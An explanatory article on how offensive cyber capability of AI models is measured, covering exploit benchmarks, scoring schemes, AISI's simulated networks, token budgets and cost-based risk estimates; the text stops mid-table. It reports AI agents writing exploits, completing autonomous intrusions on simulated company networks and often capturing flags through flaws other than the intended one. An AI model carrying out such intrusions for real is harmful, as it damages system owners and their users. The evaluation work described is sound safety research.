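# Assessing AI offensive cyber capability beyond exploit generation

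## What offensive cyber capability includes

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems, or to spy on, alter or disable them, without the owner's permission. In AI safety, the term covers whatever an AI model can contribute to such an attack, whether it acts alone or assists a person. AI developers and government institutes try to measure it, often before a model's release, because a capable model could let more people carry out serious attacks and help existing attackers carry out more.

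Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. To use the flaw, someone has to write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it, for example to open a protected file or run commands on another person's machine. This is usually only the start of the attack. An intruder who controls one employee's laptop may still have to learn the layout of the company's network, reach the server with the valuable records and copy them out before anyone notices. The sequence of steps from first access to the attacker's goal is called the attack chain, or "kill chain" in much of the security literature.

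Tests of AI models cover different amounts of that chain. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model solves a self-contained security puzzle to recover a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can run a whole attack chain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, builds such ranges. According to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models have beaten the hardest of them.

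A score also depends on the conditions of the test. A language model only produces text, so testers put it in a scaffold, which is software that runs it in a loop and gives it tools and memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are scaffolds, and a model running inside one is an agent. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, which makes it a measure of computing effort. To find the limit of a model's ability, testers run it with safeguards off, meaning without the public product's refusals and filters. Developers follow no common standard for choosing scaffolds and tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns that this makes their results hard to compare.

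### What an exploit-generation test measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that isolates exploit writing. It has 898 tasks, while the earlier exploitation benchmarks in the paper's comparison had at most 200. Each task starts from a known, real flaw: 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have.

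Each target holds a flag that only such code can reach. To pass, an AI agent must capture the flag by using the flaw in the task, not some easier way in. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it did. The researchers checked two such judges against 58 attempts that people had labelled. One agreed with the human label in all 58 cases and the other in 56.

In May 2026, with a two-hour limit and the targets' standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model on more than 15. Scores have risen considerably since. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's figures are 48.5% for its specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, and 32.1% for the previous version. Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 17.5% on the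 same scale, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI runs its own implementation of ExploitGym, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

The May results also depend heavily on choices that have little to do with the model. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 157 and 120 counted, because in the other 69 and 90 cases the agents had got in through a different flaw. This strict rule makes sense for comparing models on equal terms, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the larger numbers may be better for judging danger. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard protections switched on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

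More time also helps, at least for strong models. Given six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after the second hour. Under the standard conditions, each model had one attempt at each task. Across all the experiments, including the longer runs, the models solved 239 tasks.

The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is unknown, because not every task has a confirmed exploit and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. This limit might explain why scores are lower on ExploitGym than on ExploitBench, which OpenAI described in August 2026 as the harder benchmark because more defences stay on and the agent learns less about the flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can no longer register improvement.

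ExploitGym leaves out most of the attack chain. The agent does not choose a target, deceive anyone, avoid detection or decide what to do after gaining access. It does not have to find the flaw either, and skill at finding flaws is a poor guide to skill at exploiting them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the experiment.

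There is a similar gap between performance on single tasks and on whole operations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security firm that evaluates advanced models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single-problem challenges at least once but averaged 59% on the firm's multi-step scenarios. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring, because counting a challenge as solved after one success is more generous than averaging across attempts.

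### Scoring a whole operation

To describe what those scenarios demand, the same firm developed a scoring scheme, which it sets out in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. The scheme, now at version 0.5, divides offensive skill into six capabilities:

- Vulnerability research: discovering flaws in code.
- Exploit development: writing working exploits for them.
- Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance: finding information about a target, from outside and inside its network, and putting it to use.
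- Operational security: understanding the target's defences and staying hidden from them.
- Social engineering: researching people and deceiving them with a credible pretext.
- Planning, orchestration and operational diversity: breaking a goal into ordered tasks and holding the plan together across many tools and environments.

ExploitGym tests the second of these, with some of the first when an agent wanders off to another flaw.

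The people who design a scenario score it before any model attempts it. They split it into steps and rate each step on every capability except planning, with the help of tables that describe in words what a given number stands for. The scale normally runs from 0 to 10 and refers to human difficulty. A newcomer to security research could handle anything below 4, an experienced researcher anything below 7 and an expert anything below 9, while scores from 9 to 10 call for top skills. The capability scores c₁ to cₙ then combine into one score for the step:

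step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

ln is the natural logarithm, and the subtraction at the end cancels the contribution of capabilities that score zero. Because each extra point multiplies the difficulty, the hardest capability has the most influence on the combined score. A step that scores 3.0 on exploit development and 1.9 on operational security has a combined score of 3.2, while a step with two capabilities at 3.0 scores 3.7. The same formula combines the steps into a scenario. Planning is included once, at the end, as a score divided by five, so it can add at most two points on the ordinary scale.

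Irregular applied the scheme to a ten-step exercise that the American non-profit MITRE modelled on APT29, a group that analysts widely attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest steps were moving to a second machine, which scored 3.4, and collecting and removing data, which scored 3.0. The whole scenario scored 5.4, which is outside the newcomer's range even though every step falls within it. Planning scored 4.2 and contributed 0.84 of the two-point difference between the hardest step and the total. The rest comes from the number of steps.

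It is unclear how reliable the 5.4 is, since the firm itself calls the scale subjective and the two-point cap its current best estimate. The firm also scores difficulty for people because difficulty for models is a less established idea. A model's skill can be uneven even within one narrow ability, so it might well pass a step rated 6 and fail one rated 2. The step-by-step profile therefore seems more useful than the total, because it shows where an attempt failed.

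The boundaries of the six capabilities are also choices, and they have changed. An earlier scheme, Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, last updated in April 2025, counted the development of malicious software as a capability and left out planning on the grounds that it is not specific to security. SOLVE+ includes planning and drops malicious software development, which it treats as a mixture of ordinary programming and skills already on the list. It also excludes anything that needs physical presence near the target. The earlier scheme had a separate list of "cyber-strengths", rare advantages, such as breaking common encryption methods, that would let an attacker greatly increase the number of attacks or reach targets that are otherwise safe. None of the six headings in SOLVE+ mentions breaking encryption.

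### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Writers on AI and cyber risk often ask whether a model removes a bottleneck, and they use the word for two quite different obstacles.

One meaning of "bottleneck" is a stage of an attack that takes so much skill, time or money that it limits how many attacks happen. An example is researching a thousand employees and writing each of them a persuasive false message. Many people know how to do this, but few have the time. A model that does the work for a few cents per message could sharply increase the number of attacks without any new technique. The Frontier Model Forum mostly has this meaning in mind when it advises developers to find the stages that hold attackers back and test whether a model makes them easier. OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability likewise refers to "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

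The other is an unsolved bottleneck, a technical obstacle for which no workable method is publicly known. Breaking AES, a standard encryption method, is an example. Trying every key would work in principle, but the shortest AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to search with any budget or number of staff. The word "publicly" is necessary because an intelligence agency could have a method that it has never disclosed.

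A task can lack a published answer without being an unsolved bottleneck. Many ExploitGym tasks may have had no known exploit when the benchmark appeared, but decades of research had produced general techniques for exploiting those kinds of flaws. The agent had to adapt such techniques to a new case, which can be very hard even when it requires no new idea.

One way past an unsolved bottleneck is to reformulate it as a problem that known or practical methods can solve. A harmless example comes from eighteenth-century Königsberg, a Prussian city where seven bridges joined four pieces of land. The problem was to find a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Trying every route could mean checking 5,040 different orders of the bridges. The mathematician Leonhard Euler instead noticed that a walker who passes through a piece of land uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. A piece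 of land with an odd number of bridges must therefore be the start or the end of the walk, so there can be at most two such pieces. In Königsberg all four pieces had an odd number of bridges (five, three, three and three), so no such walk exists.

Euler had reduced the search for a route to counting the junctions with an odd number of bridges. This saves an afternoon when there are seven bridges. Nobody could ever try every order of a thousand bridges, but the count would still take minutes. If the walk must instead visit every piece of land exactly once, nobody knows a comparably quick test that works for all maps.

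### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. Uplift is how much more a given person can do with the model than with only a search engine and existing tools. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group uses the model and another does not. Risk is the expected harm from attacks. It depends on how likely attacks are and how much damage they would do, which in turn depend on who wants to attack and how well the targets are defended.

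The three can differ even for a single model. With filters off, GPT-5.5 wrote 120 successful exploits in the ExploitGym experiments. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's ordinary filters and used their default instructions, every attempt failed, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. The model's capability was the same in both cases, but with the filters on it offered almost no uplift at this task to an ordinary customer who had not found a way around them.

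Irregular suggests reading a SOLVE+ score as an estimate of uplift, on the grounds that a model that completes an expert-level step supplies expert-level ability to its operator. This works well for novices but less well for professionals. On that reading, an experienced attacker who could perform every step unaided would gain nothing, yet such an attacker would benefit greatly from a model that ran fifty operations at once. Difficulty scores do not measure the benefit of handing a resource-intensive phase to a model. AI companies' safety policies have a similar gap. Most concentrate on help for low-skilled attackers and, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, they generally include little about highly skilled and well-funded groups. The companies mostly base their thresholds on capability. Risk is closer to what they care about, but estimates of it are too uncertain to use reliably.

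### Why defenders use the same abilities

That uncertainty is partly because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A software maintainer with hundreds of reported flaws has to decide which to fix first, and a working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is serious. Exploits also show whether a protective measure works. Filters that stop attackers also hinder this work, so OpenAI gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. On the company's internal test of advanced security requests, its specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber model completed 95.0%, compared with 1.5% for the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol.

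The benefits to defenders are already substantial. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that finds flaws, works out whether an attacker could exploit them and writes repairs. In one run, it confirmed 948 Linux flaws that would let a user gain unauthorised privileges and generated patches for them, for $1.2 million in computing costs, or roughly $1,270 each. An attacker with a comparable system could stop after finding exploitable flaws, while a defender still has to get each patch accepted and installed.

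## The case for simulated networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* makes the main argument for simulated networks, which is that even the hardest capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, whereas an attacker has to combine them. A real attack chain can have dozens of steps and may take human experts hours to weeks to complete.

Small differences in reliability on single steps can become large differences over a whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²), while a model with a 99% chance would finish about 72%. Real attempts are more forgiving, because an agent can notice a mistake, go back and try another route. But short tasks barely test that ability, so evaluators can't work out the result for a whole attack from scores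 on its parts.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark built around complete scenarios, is based on a similar observation that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests understate the risk. These failures seem to suggest that the tests overstate it, since a model that cannot combine its skills is less dangerous than its task scores imply, but single-task scores are a poor guide to risk in either case.

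### What capture-the-flag tasks leave out

AISI used capture-the-flag tasks heavily before it built ranges. A computer can grade these tasks instantly, which mattered because developers often gave AISI only a short time with a new model before release. Tasks from public competitions also come with records of how human players performed. But players post solutions online, and these may end up in a model's training data, so AISI also commissioned private tasks.

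Private tasks did not solve the deeper problems, which Ghanem (2025) describes in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Most capture-the-flag tasks run only on Linux servers, although company networks are full of Windows machines. The tasks usually consist of a handful of containers (small isolated environments on one computer) that can all connect to each other, so an agent can quickly map the whole target, and there are few false leads. Scoring is pass or fail, which doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. Finding the flag also doesn't show that an intruder could have got data out of the network or affected a physical machine. Few of the tasks have any realistic monitoring, although Ghanem would probably want to check first whether a model can avoid detection.

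Puzzle designers leave out some of the work because it is dull, and competition players have little interest in spending hours searching a network for scraps of information. Ghanem suspects that comparing models with people matters most on this kind of work. That seems plausible, since a model does not get bored, and tedium is one of the things that make an attack laborious for humans.

None of these limits is inherent in the format. A designer could add a Windows machine to one task, or a monitoring system to another. AISI decided it was better to build whole networks from scratch.

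### How AISI builds and scores a range

Cyber ranges existed long before language models, mostly to train security staff. Ghanem found few that suited AI testing. Training ranges often demonstrate one particular vulnerability and offer little else. Some software can generate ranges automatically from a stock of ready-made weaknesses, but it has trouble making the parts fit together, for example by placing a document on one machine that reveals something useful about another. The people best able to build realistic ranges are mostly busy defending real networks.

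AISI's ranges consist of virtual machines, each a simulated computer with its own operating system, running on dedicated physical servers. Engineers can mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and safely install outdated software. Simulated industrial controllers let them check whether an attack would have had a physical effect. The agent starts inside the network, because AISI assumes an attacker has many ways of getting in. The ranges therefore don't test the beginning of the attack chain, including any attempt to trick an employee into handing over a password.

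The first of AISI's two original ranges, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected internal database and copy out sensitive data. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

The designers divide each attack into steps in advance. The Last Ones has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and Cooling Tower has seven steps. An agent that completes half the steps of The Last Ones before its tokens run out scores 16, whereas a pass-or-fail test would give it zero. AISI usually runs five to fifteen attempts and averages their scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal about partial progress. Like an intruder,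 it has to judge whether a line of attack is working.

### Seven models on two ranges

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the last at the same token budget.

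The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The attempt therefore covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated human time, because the completed steps would take an expert 16 minutes each on average and the remaining ten would take 48. Counting every step equally overstates the progress of an agent that completes the short steps and stops at the long ones. The time estimates are rough, and AISI's later reports put the whole attack at about 20 hours.

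Progress on the industrial range was much slower. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven, and no attempt got past the third.

### What a larger token budget buys

AISI ran the models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the budget. As a formula:

average steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

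Here a and b are constants for a given model, and b is the number of steps gained when the token budget increases tenfold. For Opus 4.6, the average rose from 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens to 16 with 100 million, so b is about 6. That is an improvement of roughly 60%, similar to the largest gain in the seven-model study (59%).

On the same line, each doubling of the token budget adds a little under two steps. Adding 10 million tokens to a budget of 10 million therefore gives the same gain as adding 50 million to a budget of 50 million.

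Eighteen months of model development added about eight steps at a fixed token budget, and raising that budget tenfold gave Opus 4.6 another six. AISI points out that raising the budget takes no particular technical skill from the person running the model. McFadyen and colleagues list a spending limit of around $80 per attempt on The Last Ones, so it does not take much money either.

At the same rate, Opus 4.6 would need about 2.6 more tenfold increases in its token budget, to nearly 40 billion tokens, to complete the remaining 16 steps. At $80 per 100 million tokens, one attempt would cost around $30,000. This is only an illustration, because the trend may not continue, and a single step beyond the model's ability would stop its progress. A few months later, a better model finished the attack within 100 million tokens.

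AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a plausible reason for the logarithmic pattern. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs for it, so each larger budget lets the agent complete another set of longer tasks. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could finish it.

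Token budgets also matter for self-contained tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Models released from November 2025 onwards gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, which often got lost or could not recover from a failure. Testing with a fixed limit therefore understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, and can make progress look slower than it is.

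The seven-model study reported no plateau, but later work qualifies this. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve was still rising at the maximum budget:

g = (y(max) − y(max/2)) / log₁₀(2)

y is the average percentage of steps completed at a given budget, and dividing by log₁₀(2) converts the gain from one doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase. The researchers counted growth as weak if g was below one percentage point, which is about a third of one step on The Last Ones. Three of the five models they examined there were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. They suspect opposite causes: Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

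Attackers could improve the scaffold as well as use more tokens. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks refining the scaffold around one model. On a set of practice tasks, the new scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic one needed, which is equivalent to making the token budget nearly eight times larger. AISI normally tests with a fairly simple scaffold, so its range scores are better read as a minimum than as an upper limit.

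### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, which equaled the best single attempt in the seven-model study. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 followed, completing the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on AISI's results.

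These numbers soon changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports 3 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5. It also reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the model tested, and a developer can substantially change a model's results without announcing a new product.

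The two leading models placed in the opposite order on AISI's suite of narrow tasks. The suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty, the highest called expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at expert tasks and Mythos Preview in 68.6%, according to The Decoder. AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73%. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

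The gap of 2.8 percentage points between the two leading models is within the margin of error, and one extra success in ten attempts at a range is no stronger evidence of a difference. Both kinds of test suggest that the models are about equally capable, so the range did not help to rank them in this comparison.

The range tests did add a result that is easier to interpret. A company cannot tell from a 70% score on expert puzzles what would happen if an intruder got into its network. After the range tests, AISI could conclude that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. The institute did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because its ranges had no active defenders and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American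 research organisation RAND, also calls for tests that include active defenders.

The ranges were also still too hard for models to complete every time. Leading models had been solving all the basic capture-the-flag tasks since at least February 2026. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often on even the longest narrow tasks that AISI had trouble estimating their time horizons, the length of task that a model can reliably complete. But The Last Ones still showed a difference between a model that finished 3 times in 10 and one that finished 6 times.

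That advantage did not last long. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. In light of the assessment, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that complete intrusions into weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. The spring scores are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved a better-protected range with no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

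### What an average step count can hide

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps in April combines three complete attacks with seven attempts that ended, on average, just past the halfway point. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 in total. The complete attacks account for 96 of these, or 32 each, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each.

Two models with the same average could pose very different threats. Suppose one model always stops at step 16, while another finishes half its attempts and fails at the first step in the rest. Both average 16 steps, but only the second reaches the database and steals the data. The share of complete attacks is therefore a better measure of danger than the average, at least when that share is above zero. When no attacks are completed, the average still shows whether models are getting closer.

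An average can also hide a single step that stops every attempt. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 first failed at Cooling Tower, both got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, before reaching the industrial equipment. Their attempts therefore hardly tested their skill at attacking industrial systems, and AISI noted that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily show it was bad at this.

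A blocking step also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a model could complete every step of The Last Ones except the seventeenth. It would score 16, because the fifteen steps after that one wouldn't count. If a later version could complete the seventeenth step too, the score would double, and a small improvement would look like a large one. The score of 16 would also understate how much the model could help an attacker who could do the seventeenth step by hand.

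One remedy is to test the stages separately. For one of its ranges, AISI published results for the first three of nine flags, with each flag scored in isolation. Models released up to October 2025 increasingly captured the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. Testing this way shows which stages are hard, but it loses the main advantage of a range, which is that errors and discoveries carry over from one stage to the next. An evaluator who wants both needs to run the complete attack and also start some attempts partway through.

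Repeating the attempts is just as important. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of ranges that other researchers can use, provides evidence from outside AISI. The leading systems it tested completed a fair share of the tasks, but their results varied widely between attempts, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in. A model's best attempt and its average can therefore give quite different impressions, and an attacker who can make many attempts and does not mind being noticed may need only the best one.

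## The case for measuring cost and risk

A complete attack on a simulated network shows that a model can do the work, but not whether anyone would use it for this, whom they would attack or how much damage they would cause. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many researchers present success on a test as direct evidence of risk. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A capability test identifies a hazard and supplies part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works. The rest of the frequency estimate and the estimate of consequences require evidence from outside the test.

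The main example is phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write such messages well and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the shutdown of Freenom's free domain name programme. If losing free domain names had that much effect, writing the messages was probably never what limited the number of attacks.

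Alternatively, attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge, or researchers may have tested the wrong skill. The security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a model's ability to write a convincing email would be of little use to them.

### From a test score to a risk estimate

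Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose adding four questions about adoption to the test score. Does the model make an existing attack much cheaper? Does it let one group attack many more targets at once? Can people with little training use it? Are attackers at least as likely to evade existing defences when they use it? The consequences then depend on which groups adopt the model and what they want, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

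One test of this approach gave chat assistants 100 technical questions that an intruder might ask during an attack, each worded so that it could have an innocent purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered between 90% and 99% of them. GPT-4 and Claude were right slightly more than half the time, and Gemini a third of the time. The answers were marked partly by automatic keyword matching, which can reject a correct answer.

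Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from these assistants as only moderate, even though the test results suggested that the assistants would help with attacks and do so fairly competently. The assistants made attackers somewhat faster and helped them learn known techniques sooner, but they didn't cut costs dramatically, let one person attack many more targets, or enable a complete novice to carry out a whole attack.

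"Moderate" is the researchers' own judgement, and they had no data on real attackers to check it against. Someone who gave more weight to faster learning could reasonably have reached a different rating from the same answers. The rating also applies to the chat assistants of early 2025. The paper warned that the risk would rise if open-weight models became much more accurate or if someone released tools that automated the work after a break-in. Both developments are now much closer, since an open-weight model can complete intrusions into weakly defended networks.

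### When an attack pays

One of the paper's recommendations is to report costs alongside success rates. The reason is easiest to see for criminals who attack for money. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley points out that their average gain has to exceed their average cost, and that the average must include failed attempts. In a simplified form:

success rate × value of the target > cost of an attempt

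Dividing both sides by the success rate gives the lowest value at which a target is worth attacking. The table uses invented numbers to compare a human specialist with a cheap, unreliable AI agent.

| | Human specialist | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $10,000 | $200 |
| Success rate | 50% | 5% |
| Target must be worth more than | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Average result of attacking an $8,000 target | $6,000 loss | $200 profit |
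| Target must be worth more than, if choosing it costs another $300 | $20,600 | $10,000 |

The agent can profitably attack every target worth between $4,000 and $20,000, all targets the specialist would leave alone. Small organisations usually far outnumber large ones, so this could mean many new victims. But a benchmark that reported only success rates would make the specialist look ten times as dangerous as the agent.

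Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about software in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. An LLM that lowers the development cost makes less popular programs worth attacking too. Its mistakes matter less than they would in most jobs, because if 10% of attempts fail by targeting vulnerabilities that don't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value.

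This argument can miss costs other than the technical work. In the last row of the table, an extra $300 for choosing a target barely changes the specialist's break-even value but more than doubles the agent's. Once the technical work is cheap, the other costs decide whether an attack pays. Herley thinks they are often large. Suppose only one potential target in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker then has to find a visible sign about 500 times more common among the profitable targets than among the rest. Turning access into money is also hard, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Models may also reduce some of these costs, but a test of hacking skill won't measure that.

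The break-even rule does not cover every attacker, since a government may accept a heavy financial loss to get another government's secrets. Carlini and colleagues restrict their analysis to criminals seeking profit because they expected the language models of 2025 to do the most short-term harm through such criminals. They reasoned that governments already had the resources for sophisticated attacks and would gain little from those models.

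Some evaluators have begun to report costs. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks, and stopped any attempt that cost more than a fixed limit. With a limit of $2.10, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek v4 Flash 86.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 76.2%. The cost per solved task was under $1.50 for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and $3.18 for Opus. These figures are for puzzles, cover only a small part of the cost of an attempt in the formula, and don't measure the value of a target.

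### Why most targets used to be safe

Most people take few security precautions and still escape serious harm. Herley attributes this to a scarcity of attackers. With two billion internet users, even two million attackers would have a thousand users each, so hardly anyone could be singled out for a determined attack. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. This might open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

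Irregular uses "attacker scarcity" for a version of this that concerns skilled attackers. In *Offense at Scale*, the firm explains that a software company with 50 employees has had little to fear from experts, even if its defences were poor, because they had more valuable targets. Irregular expects this protection to weaken as models make the difficult stages of an attack cheap. It also argues that a model only needs to speed up the stages that require an expert, even if a person directs the rest. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion about scarce human labour in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*.

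Irregular sells evaluations of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. The economic reasoning predates the firm and does not depend on it. The evidence that scarcity is already ending is weaker, because it consists mainly of results from the firm's own tests. Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticise inferring a change in the threat directly from such results. Better evidence would be an increase in skilled attacks on small organisations that attackers used to ignore.

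Defenders can use cheap expertise too, but they may have to spread it more thinly because they have to protect every weak point, while an attacker can pick one. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report, argues that if the best AI remains expensive to run, attackers could afford to use it on a chosen target when defenders could not afford to use it across their whole network.

Kassianik and colleagues found a hint of another asymmetry, that a larger budget may improve offence more than defence. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased DeepSeek v4 Flash's score on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, from 76.1% to 86.4%. On a set of defensive exercises, in which the model investigates a past intrusion by searching security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. This comparison covers one model, and the starting limits differ.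 Several better models scored above 90% on the defensive exercises for $2.10 or less per question, so the spending limit was not what constrained defensive performance there.

### Pricing an attack phase by phase

To measure how much a model lowers the cost of an attack, evaluators first need to know what the attack costs without it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a way to do this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They compare it to measuring inflation: evaluators could track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians track the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

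To fill the basket, the researchers started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They added incident records from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and a public database of major attacks. From these they selected types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The result was seven archetypes:

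- phishing;
- malicious software, including ransomware;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's access to its database;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages;
- zero-day attacks, which use vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker.

The AI cases include attackers' use of Google's own Gemini models, so the basket probably leans towards activity that Google is able to see.

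To find the costly phases, Rodriguez and colleagues next divided attacks into the seven phases of a standard attack chain and drew up a first list of obstacles from Mandiant's records. They then asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the direct expenses for every phase and the number of days it would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI. Seven attacks received two independent estimates. For the other six, a second expert commented on the first expert's figures.

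The researchers converted days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck, or costly phase, if it took at least 10% of the total.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was costly (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious tools | 9 | 35.9% |
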